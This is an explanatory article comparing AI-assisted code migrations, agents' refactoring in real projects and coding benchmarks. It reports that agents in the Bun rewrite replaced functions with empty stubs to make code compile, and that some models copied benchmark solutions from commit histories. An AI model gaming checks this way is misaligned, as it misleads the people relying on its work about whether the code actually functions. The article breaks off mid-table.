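Amazon used its coding assistant, Amazon Q, to upgrade applications from Java 8 or 11 to Java 17. The assistant analyses an application, rewrites code that no longer works and runs the tests. In April 2024, Amazon announced that a team of five had upgraded more than 1,000 applications in two days. That August, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote, in a post quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, that Amazon had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months. Developers reviewed the changes and shipped 79 percent without further edits. Digiday gives the total as 30,000 applications. None of these figures shows how many upgrades failed or caused problems later.

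Uber completed a comparable migration using rules. According to its engineers Mishra and Vejju, the company had over 600,000 JUnit 4 tests in 15 million lines of code. Moving them to JUnit 5 meant changing 1.25 million lines. Uber used OpenRewrite, which applies fixed rules to Java code, and an internal system that distributed the changes. A summary on daily.dev reports that the engineers also tried generative AI but rejected it because its results were inconsistent. However, Gergely credits AI with the migration in *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, a 2026 issue of the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter, and says it took two engineers four months. The account of OpenRewrite is more specific and probably right. If so, a large migration that would take too long by hand doesn't necessarily need a model.

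Google also relied mainly on rules when it made its software run on Arm processors as well as the older x86 type. In *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025) classified 38,156 commits from this project. About 84 percent changed build or configuration files, often by a single line, and only about 1 percent adapted the programs' code. A rule-based system generated 31,984 of the commits.

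Fixed rules can't handle an unexpected build error or failed test, so Google built an agent for those cases. To test it, researchers undid 245 past fixes and asked the agent to solve the same problems. It solved 30 percent of them. The agent used a version of Gemini 2.5, so newer agents would probably do better.

### Old code with no tests

*Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026), by the French AI company Mistral, describes moving 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The program, which simulates underground reservoirs, had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

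Fortran and C++ encourage such different designs that nobody could check the translation line by line. In the Fortran program, functions share data through global memory. In one of Mistral's examples, a Fortran function calculates the density of gas in every cell of a grid and stores the results in a global array. The C++ version calculates and returns a single density, and the loop over the cells has moved elsewhere.

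Before migrating anything, the team therefore built a way to compare the two programs' numbers. The operator's engineers chose important points in the calculation, and agents added lines to the Fortran program that saved its values at those points. Tests then loaded the saved values into the C++ program and compared its results with the Fortran program's. For example, if the old program had calculated a density of 42.71834, the new one had to produce the same number. Like a characterization test, this method covers only the cases that the team runs.

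Mistral also had more than a hundred agents document the old code, starting with functions that call no others and working upwards. The migration itself took three attempts:

- One agent per Fortran subroutine worked without supervision for a week. The result ran, but it was essentially Fortran written in C++, with the same global data and tangled jumps between lines.
- Agents with separate roles (planning, coding, testing and reviewing) wrote much better code. But they got stuck on some bugs, and nobody was available to help them.
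- A person then ran the coding, testing and reviewing agents on one module at a time and stepped in when they got stuck.

Mistral sells these agents but, to its credit, describes the failed attempts. Sfiligoi (2026), of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, reports a similar experience with a 60,000-line Fortran program that simulates solid materials. Converting it to parallel C++ took a few months with the help of language models, but the models were inadequate on their own.

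Much larger systems in banking and government run on COBOL, another old language. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) argues that modernising such systems stalled because understanding the code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI reverses this. Mistral's documentation work makes the argument plausible, but Anthropic has a product to sell, and detailed public accounts of finished COBOL migrations are hard to find.

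In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) recommends that a person divide an old codebase into zones before agents start. Agents can work freely where the tests are good. Elsewhere they need characterization tests first, and a person should oversee every step in sensitive code such as billing. This advice comes from experience and has not been tested, but Mistral's unsupervised attempts show why some preparation is worthwhile.

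### Rewriting Bun with 64 agents

The developers of the JavaScript tool Bun could check their move from Zig to Rust much more easily. Their test suite makes more than a million checks, and it is written in TypeScript, so it works whichever language Bun uses.

Sumner spent three hours working out a translation guide with Claude and tried it on three files. Up to 64 agents then translated all 1,448 files, about 535,000 lines of Zig. At least two other agents checked each agent's code for faults. At first, the agents ran commands that disrupted one another's work. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced some functions with empty ones. Sumner responded by changing the agents' instructions rather than repairing the code by hand.

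The team merged the Rust version after 11 days and about $165,000 in model fees. By July 2026, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions that the rewrite had introduced. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but Rust removes a `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive. The assertion contained a call that updated a list of files. Without that call, a feature that reloads web pages during development broke in the released version, though it still worked in the developers' test version.

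Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model used for the rewrite, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Other teams may find the result hard to match. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely points out that the rewrite took a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it would work.

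### How companies estimate the time saved

Gergely's article on migrations also covers the software company Asana, which used OpenAI's Codex to replace Enzyme in its remaining 3,000 or so test files. The table compares Asana's figures with those of the other companies.

| Migration | Time with a model | Estimate without a model | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 39 IDs | 12 months, 3 developers | About twice as long | The three developers' judgement |
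| Amazon, Java upgrades | Under 6 months for over half its systems | 4,500 developer-years more | Dependencies updated, at a day or more each |
| Airbnb, 3,500 test files | 6 weeks | 1.5 years | Company estimate |
| Asana, over 3,000 test files | 2 weeks | $6 million | Time per file, times the number of files |
| Salesforce, 57,000 tests | 9 months | 6 years | Company estimate |
| Bun, Zig to Rust | 11 days | 3 engineers for a year | Sumner's estimate |

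None of these companies had a similar group of developers do the same work without a model, so the savings figures depend on the estimates in the third column.

Airbnb and Asana made the same switch with a similar number of files, but their estimates differ widely. At the $300,000 per engineer that OpenAI used in its calculation, Asana's $6 million would pay for 20 years of one engineer's work, about 13 times Airbnb's estimate. Asana's tests may have been harder, but probably not by that much. Its manager told Gergely that the team had been generous about the time per file, and the calculation didn't account for people getting faster with practice. OpenAI also described the project as "5 years of engineering work", but five years was how long Asana expected the job to take as low-priority work done between other tasks. The $12,000 that Asana reported spending covers models and computing,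 not its engineers' time.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains in *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone* that it counted the Java dependencies it had updated and assumed that each would take a developer a day or more. The estimate of 4,500 years of developer work comes to roughly 36 working days for each of the 30,000 applications. That fits Jassy's figure of 50 days for a typical upgrade, but it leaves out any time developers would save by reusing a fix or writing a rule. The $260 million is a separate annual saving from needing fewer computers, because Java 17 runs faster, and upgrading by hand would eventually have brought the same saving.

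Google's estimate of a 50 percent saving has different problems. Nobody tracked the time, and the three developers who made the estimate had also helped improve the tool. Google had defined success in advance as a saving of at least 50 percent, which may have influenced their answer. In another migration, between two Java time libraries, team leads estimated a saving of 89 percent, but only for small groups of related files. Google was still working on the largest groups when Nikolov and colleagues reported the estimate.

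Companies also choose which projects to write about, and a team whose migration failed has little reason to publish, so the typical saving is probably smaller than these cases suggest. Still, Airbnb's estimate of 1.5 years would have to be very wrong to erase its saving, since even a third of that, six months, is about four times the six weeks the migration took.

Some findings are more reliable because they don't depend on guessing how much work a manual migration would have taken. Google, Airbnb, Mistral and the Bun team all checked the model's code with builds, tests or numerical comparisons, even where they also had models review it. People also had to handle cases the model couldn't finish. Preparation took much of the time too. Airbnb's main run, four days of tuning and final week of manual fixes add up to about two weeks, so much of the six weeks presumably went into building the pipeline.

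### Waiting for reviewers

Bloomberg has published unusually full results, including the changes its teams didn't accept. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two migrations. One moved C++ projects from an internal build system to CMake, a widely used alternative. The other changed how the company packages Python programs, so that each program includes its own dependencies instead of sharing them with others. The table shows the status of the pull requests on 30 June 2026, at least two months after the pipeline opened them.

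| Outcome | C++ builds (2,039 pull requests) | Python packaging (294) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The main obstacle was getting teams to review, test and deploy the changes. A faster or cheaper model wouldn't have helped with the 1,375 pull requests that nobody had made a decision on. Neither migration had a deadline, and the teams would have to do the work and take the risk now for a benefit that might come years later.

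The C++ changes were easier to trust. The model only extracted facts, such as library names, from the old build file, and the pipeline used fixed templates to generate the new one. It then built the project and ran its tests before opening a pull request.

A Python change could pass every check and still fail in use. For example, a program that imports the module `PIL` needs the package `pillow`, and a wrong choice of package might not show up until the program ran. Bloomberg reduced such mistakes by providing the model with logs of the modules the company's programs had actually loaded, but a program's owners still had to deploy it to be sure it worked.

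Earlier checking may not explain the whole difference in merge rates. The C++ projects were also more alike, their migration had started sooner, and an engineer was available part-time to help with reviews.

A rejected pull request could still be useful. The rejected Python pull requests came from 51 repositories. In 34 of these, the owners later did the migration themselves, and in 14 cases they reused most of the generated changes. Some owners had closed the original pull request because they couldn't add their own edits to it, a limitation Bloomberg plans to fix.

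The team estimates that the merged changes replaced well over a thousand days of manual work, counting up to two days per change. The team did not subtract the time spent building the pipelines or reviewing the changes.

Google ran into the same limit. During the JUnit migration, it capped the number of changes it generated each week to avoid overwhelming reviewers. The two largest ID migrations also needed a slow rollout, which the pipeline did not speed up. Even Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects*, which promotes using agents, acknowledges that "change management still sets the pace".

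For the Arm project, Google automated much of the rollout. A monitoring system gradually moves each application to Arm machines and checks for crashes and errors. If the application does worse than on x86, the system stops running it on Arm, reports a bug to the application's owners and tries again after 30 days. Google had to move 1.8 percent of one large group of applications back to x86 during early testing and less than 0.8 percent in the final phase.

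The owners also came to trust the process, refusing the change for 5 percent of roughly the first 300 packages and 0.6 percent of the next 600. Google then approved the rest centrally. Central approval suited these changes because most added only a line or two of configuration and Google could easily reverse them. It would be much harder to justify for a rewrite like Bun's, where a mistake could be anywhere in the program.

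## What agents' refactoring does to real projects

Companies plan large migrations and assign engineers to supervise them. Agents also refactor during routine work. For example, a developer asks for a feature, a fix or some tidying, and the agent's pull request also renames a few variables and adds a helper function.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests by five agents (Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 GitHub projects. The data end on 1 August 2025, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), so these agents are now well over a year old.

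Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, used this dataset to study refactoring in Java. They removed coursework, tutorials and other toy projects, which left 14,998 commits from 12,256 pull requests. RefactoringMiner found 51,412 refactorings in 5,789 of the commits. (The 2026 journal version revised many of the preprint's figures, including this count.)

In 3,907 commits, or 26.1 percent of the total, RefactoringMiner detected a refactoring and the commit message contained a term from a list meant to suggest refactoring. The list includes general words such as "add", "fix" and "create", so a message like "Add export button" would match. A language model later classified 446 of these commits as bug fixes. Agents therefore probably set out to refactor in fewer than 26.1 percent of commits.

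### Mostly names and types

The table shows some common types as a share of all refactorings. The agents' figures come from the 3,907 commits, and the figures for people come from an earlier study of other projects.

| Refactoring | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Change a variable's type | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| Rename a parameter | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Rename a method | 4.3% | 4.4% |
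| Change a parameter's type | 3.6% | 6.2% |

Agents' refactorings are a little more local than people's. Changes that stay inside a block of code make up 27.6 percent of agents' refactorings and 24.4 percent of people's. The choice of projects could explain a gap this small. Extract Method accounts for only 3.0 percent of agents' refactorings.

Horikawa and colleagues class 52.4 percent of the agents' refactorings as high-level, a category that covers any change to the signature of a class, method or field. Renaming a method counts, so the figure doesn't show that agents were redesigning software. Moving a class is a bigger change, but five commits account for 32 percent of those moves.

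A language model also labelled the purpose of each commit, using the commit message, the pull request's title and the refactorings in the commit. Maintainability was the most common purpose, at 52.5 percent, followed by readability at 28.1 percent. Only 1.1 percent of commits aimed to remove duplicated code, and 4.6 percent aimed to make code reusable. In a survey of Microsoft developers published in 2014, the equivalent figures were 13.7 and 12.9 percent.

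Survey answers and a model's labels aren't really comparable, and "maintainability" can describe almost any refactoring. When two people labelled a sample by hand, 8 of their 12 disagreements involved that category. The low figure for duplication is more informative, because a commit that merges copied code would usually mention it.

### Smaller classes, but as many smells

Horikawa and colleagues measured the code before and after each of the 3,907 commits. Refactorings that changed both a method's description and its body, such as extractions, shortened the class by a median of about 15 lines and lowered the combined complexity of its methods by about 2. Renames barely changed these measures, though a better name can still help a reader.

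Some of the larger gains are partly due to where the researchers measured. When an agent extracted a subclass, the original class lost a median of 87.5 lines, but many of those lines moved to the new class. The researchers didn't calculate totals for each project, so the projects may have been no smaller or simpler overall.

The median change in the number of code smells was zero. The average commit removed about 7 design smells and 33 smaller ones, so a few commits must have removed a great many. People's refactorings usually don't remove smells either. The study has no matching before-and-after figures for human commits, so it can't show whether agents or people refactor better.

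Maintainers merged 86.9 percent of the pull requests, but a high merge rate isn't evidence of good refactoring. The sample includes projects of any popularity, and in a small project the person who gave the agent its task may also approve the result. Reviewers may also correct the code before it is merged. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1 percent of agents' pull requests needed fixes after review. Maintainers also merge the new code before anyone has tried to build on it.

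Codex opened 94.3 percent of the pull requests in the Java study, while Claude Code opened only 27 pull requests. Codex also opened most of the pull requests in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), 321 of 438 from popular Python projects. The results may not apply to other agents, which write code differently. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), the median Codex change contained no comments, while Claude Code commented its code and nested it more deeply.

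### Refactorings mixed into other changes

In the Java study, 36.6 percent of the refactorings were in commits whose messages contained none of the listed words. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that agents often refactor nearby code while adding a feature or fixing a bug. The true share of refactorings mixed into other work could be higher because the word list is broad.

The researchers describe this unannounced refactoring as sporadic because most commits without a listed word contain no refactoring. The 18,801 unannounced refactorings came from only 1,882 commits, an average of about ten each, compared with about eight for commits with a listed word. A few huge commits could distort either average, but some unannounced refactoring clearly goes beyond a single rename.

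Suppose a developer asks an agent to give members free shipping, and the agent returns this version of `invoice_total`:

```python
def invoice_total(amounts, is_member):
    subtotal = apply_discount(sum(amounts), is_member)
    shipping = 0 if is_member or subtotal > 50 else 5
    return subtotal + shipping
```

Adding `is_member or` would have fulfilled the request. The agent also changed two names and moved the discount into `apply_discount`, so a line-by-line review tool would show nearly the whole function as new. In doing so, it changed `>=` to `>`, so a non-member with an order of exactly 50 now pays 55.

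In a pure refactoring, any difference between the old and new results is a mistake, so a fuzzer can do much of the reviewer's checking. In this commit, the results should differ for members with small orders, so a fuzzer would report many intended differences along with the faulty one, and somebody would have to sort them. If the team later drops free shipping by reverting the commit, it also loses the refactoring.

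The agent could avoid most of this trouble by making two commits, the first to refactor without changing any results and the second to add free shipping as a one-line edit. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that a project's instructions for agents require this separation. They didn't measure how much longer reviewers spend on mixed commits or how many more bugs reviewers miss in them. People also mix refactoring with other work, and the study doesn't compare how often people and agents do so.

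### When agents extend their own programs

Agents may also create more work for later refactoring. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on writing programs and then extending them several times. One program, which searches source code, starts with Python files, then has to support JavaScript and C++, then more complex search patterns, and eventually three more languages. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the tests or the earlier conversation. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total.

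The researchers measured what they call structural erosion, which is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of separate paths through the function. Erosion is the total mass of functions with complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 20, and ten functions of 16 lines with complexity 3. The large function has a mass of 200 and each small one has a mass of 12, so erosion is 200/320, or about 0.63.

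Erosion rose between the start and end of 77 percent of runs, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5 percent. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240. The function handled seven command-line options with nearly identical pairs of branches, where a developer would probably have extracted a helper. No model passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 percent of stages.

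A prompt listing bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. The share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent, a difference of only 11 stages. Since only the prompt changed, this is good evidence that instructions can produce simpler code. But with most models, erosion started lower and still rose as the program grew. The researchers didn't test a separate refactoring session between stages, so their results don't show whether regular refactoring would have stopped the rise.

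Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python repositories, where erosion averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 in the agents' programs. It rose over time in 53 percent of the repositories. This comparison can't show that agents cause more erosion than people would, because nobody gave people the same 36 problems. A new program written from a series of surprise specifications may erode faster than an established library, whoever writes it. The researchers' estimate that agents' erosion grows five times faster per step is even weaker, because an agent's step is a new set of requirements, while a repository's step is the gap between two sampled commits.

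### Building on code by agents and people

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and removed the bodies of the functions each task involved. An agent rewrote those functions until they passed the project's existing tests. The same model then attempted the original task twice, with the same tests, starting once from the agent's functions and once from the human developers'.

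The gap was largest when the follow-on task was a refactoring. The table shows how many of 70 such tasks each model completed.

| Model | Starting from human code | Starting from agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 34 | 36 |
| GLM 4.7 | 39 | 28 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 38 | 29 |

The average drop was 8.2 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for bug fixes. With 70 tasks and one attempt at each, the difference between task types could be due to chance. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger. Across all the benchmarks, 454 attempts succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other, and in 64.3 percent of them the attempt that started from the human code succeeded.

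The experiment can support a causal claim about agents that build on agents' work because only the author of the inherited code differed. It is less clear that the agents' code was harder to maintain. Standard measures of the inherited code's complexity and length didn't predict which version would do better, but changes to error handling did. For example, a human's function might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version returns an empty value.

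The existing tests missed these changes in behaviour, but the follow-on tests sometimes caught them. A language model traced the failed test to such a change in about a fifth of the cases it examined. Some of the gap may therefore come from behaviour the agent had already changed, not from code that was hard to extend.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers, found no such gap. Participants produced some programs with AI assistants and some without. New participants, assigned at random, then extended the programs without AI. There was no significant difference between the two sets of programs in how long this took or in the quality of the result.

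Random assignment makes this good evidence about what happens when people inherit the code, though it doesn't rule out a small effect. The two experiments also tested different things. In the trial, people wrote the original code with an assistant and could correct it as they went, while the agents in Patel and colleagues' experiment worked alone.

### Projects before and after adopting AI

Experiments that last hours can miss design problems that build up over months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used AIDev to follow projects that began accepting agents' pull requests.

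Both studies use difference-in-differences. If complexity rises by 50 percent in the adopting projects and by 10 percent in similar projects that didn't adopt, the estimated effect is roughly 40 percentage points. The researchers matched projects on their size, activity and recent growth, and adjusted for the amount of code. The table gives the average change after adoption, and an asterisk marks results that weren't statistically significant.

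| Measure | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Warnings from a static analyser | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

The rise in complexity lasted longer than the gain in speed. Projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months.

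These results support a causal claim only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the new tool. That is fairly plausible for Cursor, since the groups' trends didn't differ significantly beforehand, but less so for the agents. In projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request. A team about to start a big new feature might adopt an agent to help with it, and the feature would make the code more complex either way. The studies also share three authors and most of their method, so they aren't fully independent.

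### Duplicated code and moved code

The most widely quoted figures on duplication come from GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear and its partner GitKraken analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplication rose 81 percent, moved code fell 70 percent, and changes to code more than a year old fell 74 percent. Code that hides errors rose 47 percent, which is consistent with the error-handling differences that Patel and colleagues found.

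These trends have no comparison group, so they can't show that AI caused the changes. Teams, projects and GitClear's customers may all have changed over the same years. The heaviest AI users also differ from other developers, as GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* acknowledges when it discusses their higher output.

The share of moved code can also fall without any drop in refactoring. The same GitClear page reports that moved code fell from 25 percent of changed lines in 2021 to under 10 percent. If a team moves 250 lines a month but goes from changing 1,000 lines to changing 2,500, its share falls from 25 to 10 percent. The refactorings agents do most often, renaming variables and changing their types, don't move code.

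GitClear and the two adoption studies measure duplication differently, which may explain why GitClear found a large rise while the studies found small, uncertain effects. GitClear counts any repeat of five or more meaningful lines. The analyser in the adoption studies usually requires at least ten duplicated statements or 100 duplicated tokens, so it would miss many short copies. The analyser also measures the whole codebase, where years of older code can hide a recent increase.

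## Comparing refactoring with bug fixes, new features and long projects

People who call refactoring mechanical usually imply that models rewrite existing code well and do complex programming badly. A fair test would give one model both kinds of work in the same harness at about the same date, with changes of similar size and equally strict checks. None of the studies below meets all of these conditions, but a few come much closer than comparisons of headline scores do.

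### Why headline scores mislead

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of coding agents, contains 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the developers' fix. Its change must pass tests that failed before the fix and tests that passed both before and after it.

Shi and colleagues contrast GPT-5.2's score of 41.2 percent on their refactoring benchmark, SWE-Bench ProMax, with scores above 75 percent on Verified. This gap is not enough to reject the common claim and conclude that refactoring is much harder than fixing bugs, because Shi and colleagues excluded every task confined to one file, whereas 86 percent of Verified tasks involve only one. Scores also depend on the harness. GPT-5.2 scored 19 points lower on ProMax in a minimal harness, a drop more than half as large as the gap between the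 two benchmarks.

By then, the Verified scores were also unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, didn't solve consistently. Software engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. About a third of the audited tasks had tests that required details missing from the issue. One test, from the Python tool pylint, imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails unless the agent happens to choose that name. Another 19 percent had tests for features that weren't in the issue.

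The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited tasks and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16 percent. If all 82 were unsolvable, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. Some models had also seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and it could reproduce one developer's fix exactly from a fragment of the issue. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

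Pro has longer tasks from a wider range of projects. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation.

The engineers who reviewed Pro by hand judged 34.1 percent of its tasks to be broken. In 9.4 percent of all tasks, the main fault was weak tests, which let incomplete work pass. In about 25 percent, a correct solution could fail, so a score of 80.3 percent is higher than an agent should reach through skill alone. Agents may have inferred some hidden requirements from a project's conventions or memorized them in training, and the reviewers may have been too strict. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation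 firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from projects' commit histories.

### The same models on four kinds of work

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) provides a much better comparison. It tested nine recent models on 69 long tasks in November. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, and each step is a request with a time limit of two to four hours. An agent starts each step from the code it wrote in the previous one, and it solves the task only if it passes every check at every step.

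The tasks fall into four groups:

- **Migration:** moving an old project to newer technology in stages, such as taking a web application from version 4.0 of the Rails framework to version 8.1.
- **Optimisation:** making parts of a library run faster than a reference solution without changing the output.
- **New features:** adding what a real project added over successive releases, such as 12 releases of a client for the Tor network.
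- **Version upgrades:** building a tool and then changing its behaviour to match later standards, such as an interpreter for the Lua language from version 5.1 to 5.5.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved the whole task.

| Model | Migration | Optimisation | New features | Version upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.2 | 34.7 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.3 | 45.8 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
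| Gemini 4 Argon | 15.4 | 16.7 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.2 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| All nine models | 13.9 | 15.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

In migration and optimisation, the program should behave as before, apart from a few documented changes. Agents did better on these two groups than on the two that add or change behaviour. All nine models, including the five not shown, scored higher on migration than on new features or version upgrades. This is the best evidence for the common claim, although even Opus 5.5 failed four out of five migration attempts.

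The groups differ in other ways, though. Migration and optimisation begin with a working codebase, while every version upgrade begins with an empty project. One upgrade task starts with writing a PHP interpreter, a step for which the reference solution has about 37,000 lines of C. Agents also had internet access only for migrations. There are only 13 migration tasks, so a couple of easy ones could account for much of the difference. Opus 5.5's 19.2 percent on migrations is 10 successes in 52 attempts, compared with 9 in 72 for new features.

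Another 2026 benchmark, DeepSWE, doesn't allow this comparison because all 113 of its tasks are feature requests. According to Zeng and colleagues, an agent must add the feature to an existing open-source project without breaking what already works. These tasks therefore require the agent to preserve existing behaviour, as refactoring does.

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested agents on both features and refactorings in Scorch, a framework for numerical computing. But only 5 of the 199 tasks are refactorings, too few to compare with the features. The checks also differ in strictness, because the agents wrote most of the tests for their own new features. The two best agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, completed 64.8 and 58.8 percent of the tasks. Yan and Kjolstad found that agents were better at adding an operation that fits the existing design than at changing the design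 itself.

Refactoring tasks also vary a lot in difficulty, and on SWE Atlas the more mechanical tasks were easier. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the top agents completed 57 to 67 percent of tasks that moved code to a better place, which mostly means moving files and updating imports. On tasks that broke up a large piece of code, the newest models completed 49 to 51 percent and older ones completed 34 percent. Both types of task used the same harness and kind of check, but the percentages are rough because the whole set has only 70 refactoring tasks.

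### What the label on a task leaves out

Two tasks can both count as bug fixes and have little else in common. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, measured 2,487 tasks from two bug-fixing benchmarks and three feature benchmarks. They looked at three properties of the developers' solution:

- **Spread** is how widely the edits are scattered across the project's folders and files.
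- **Novelty** is the share of changed lines that are additions. A change that only adds code scores 1, and one that replaces 50 lines with 50 others scores 0.5.
- **Centrality** reflects how complex the affected code is, how often developers change it, and how closely it connects to the rest of the project.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these properties, and the two bug-fixing benchmarks differed on all three. A team that picks a benchmark by its label may therefore be testing agents on work very different from the team's own.

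The researchers then ran three Claude models and three Qwen models on every task. Successful runs tended to involve changes that were less scattered and in less central code. Novelty had no consistent relationship with success. Novelty is a crude way to distinguish new code from rewritten code, but if rewriting were much easier for models, success should have fallen as novelty rose. The study included no refactoring benchmarks, and more than half of its tasks came from one benchmark of new features.

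In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, starting from an agent's code instead of a person's lowered success on new features by 6.3 points, a drop between those for refactorings and bug fixes. The three drops are too similar to rank the task types, but they don't suggest that refactoring is the easiest.

### How long a job agents can finish

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) gave agents between 2 and 10 hours to complete projects that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. The 20 projects include building a C compiler, cloning the messaging service Slack and rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, in Rust. None of the 13 combinations of model and harness completed more than 30 percent of its attempts. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and newer ones would probably do better.

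Some SWE-Marathon projects build new software, while others rewrite a working program, with thousands of tests that compare the new version with the old one. Because the overall score combines both kinds, it can't show whether agents struggle more with new software than with rewriting.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can complete. Its researchers pay professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, time them, and fit a curve to each agent's results. The curve has roughly this form:

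P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if h is 12 hours and b is 1 (a value chosen for simplicity), the agent would complete 75 percent of 4-hour tasks and 25 percent of 36-hour tasks. The horizon isn't the time the agent spends working, which is usually much shorter.

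In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the true value could plausibly be from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the tasks and few long ones remained. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, so that set of tasks can't rank the newest models.

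The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length.

METR chose tasks with clear goals that a computer could grade, so vague instructions aren't the reason agents fail the longer ones. But tasks that take a person longer are often both bigger and more complex, and the time horizon doesn't separate size from complexity.

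In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Progress has been quick, though, on tasks that a computer can check. That same month, METR (2026) published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks.

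### Three explanations for agents' failures

An agent may fail because the work is complex, requiring a difficult idea or an understanding of the interactions among many parts of the code. It may also fail because the change is large, with many places to find and edit, because the goal is vague, or because it has no good way to check its work.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If complexity is the main problem, agents should fail at small, difficult tasks but succeed at large, simple ones. If size is the main problem, their success rate should fall as changes get larger, even when each edit is simple. If the problem is specifying and checking the work, the same agent should do much better on the same job when someone tells it exactly what to do and how to test the result.

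Four cases from earlier in this comparison of refactoring work help to separate these predictions. The yes and no entries are rough judgements.

| Job | Complex | Large | Clear goal and possible to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
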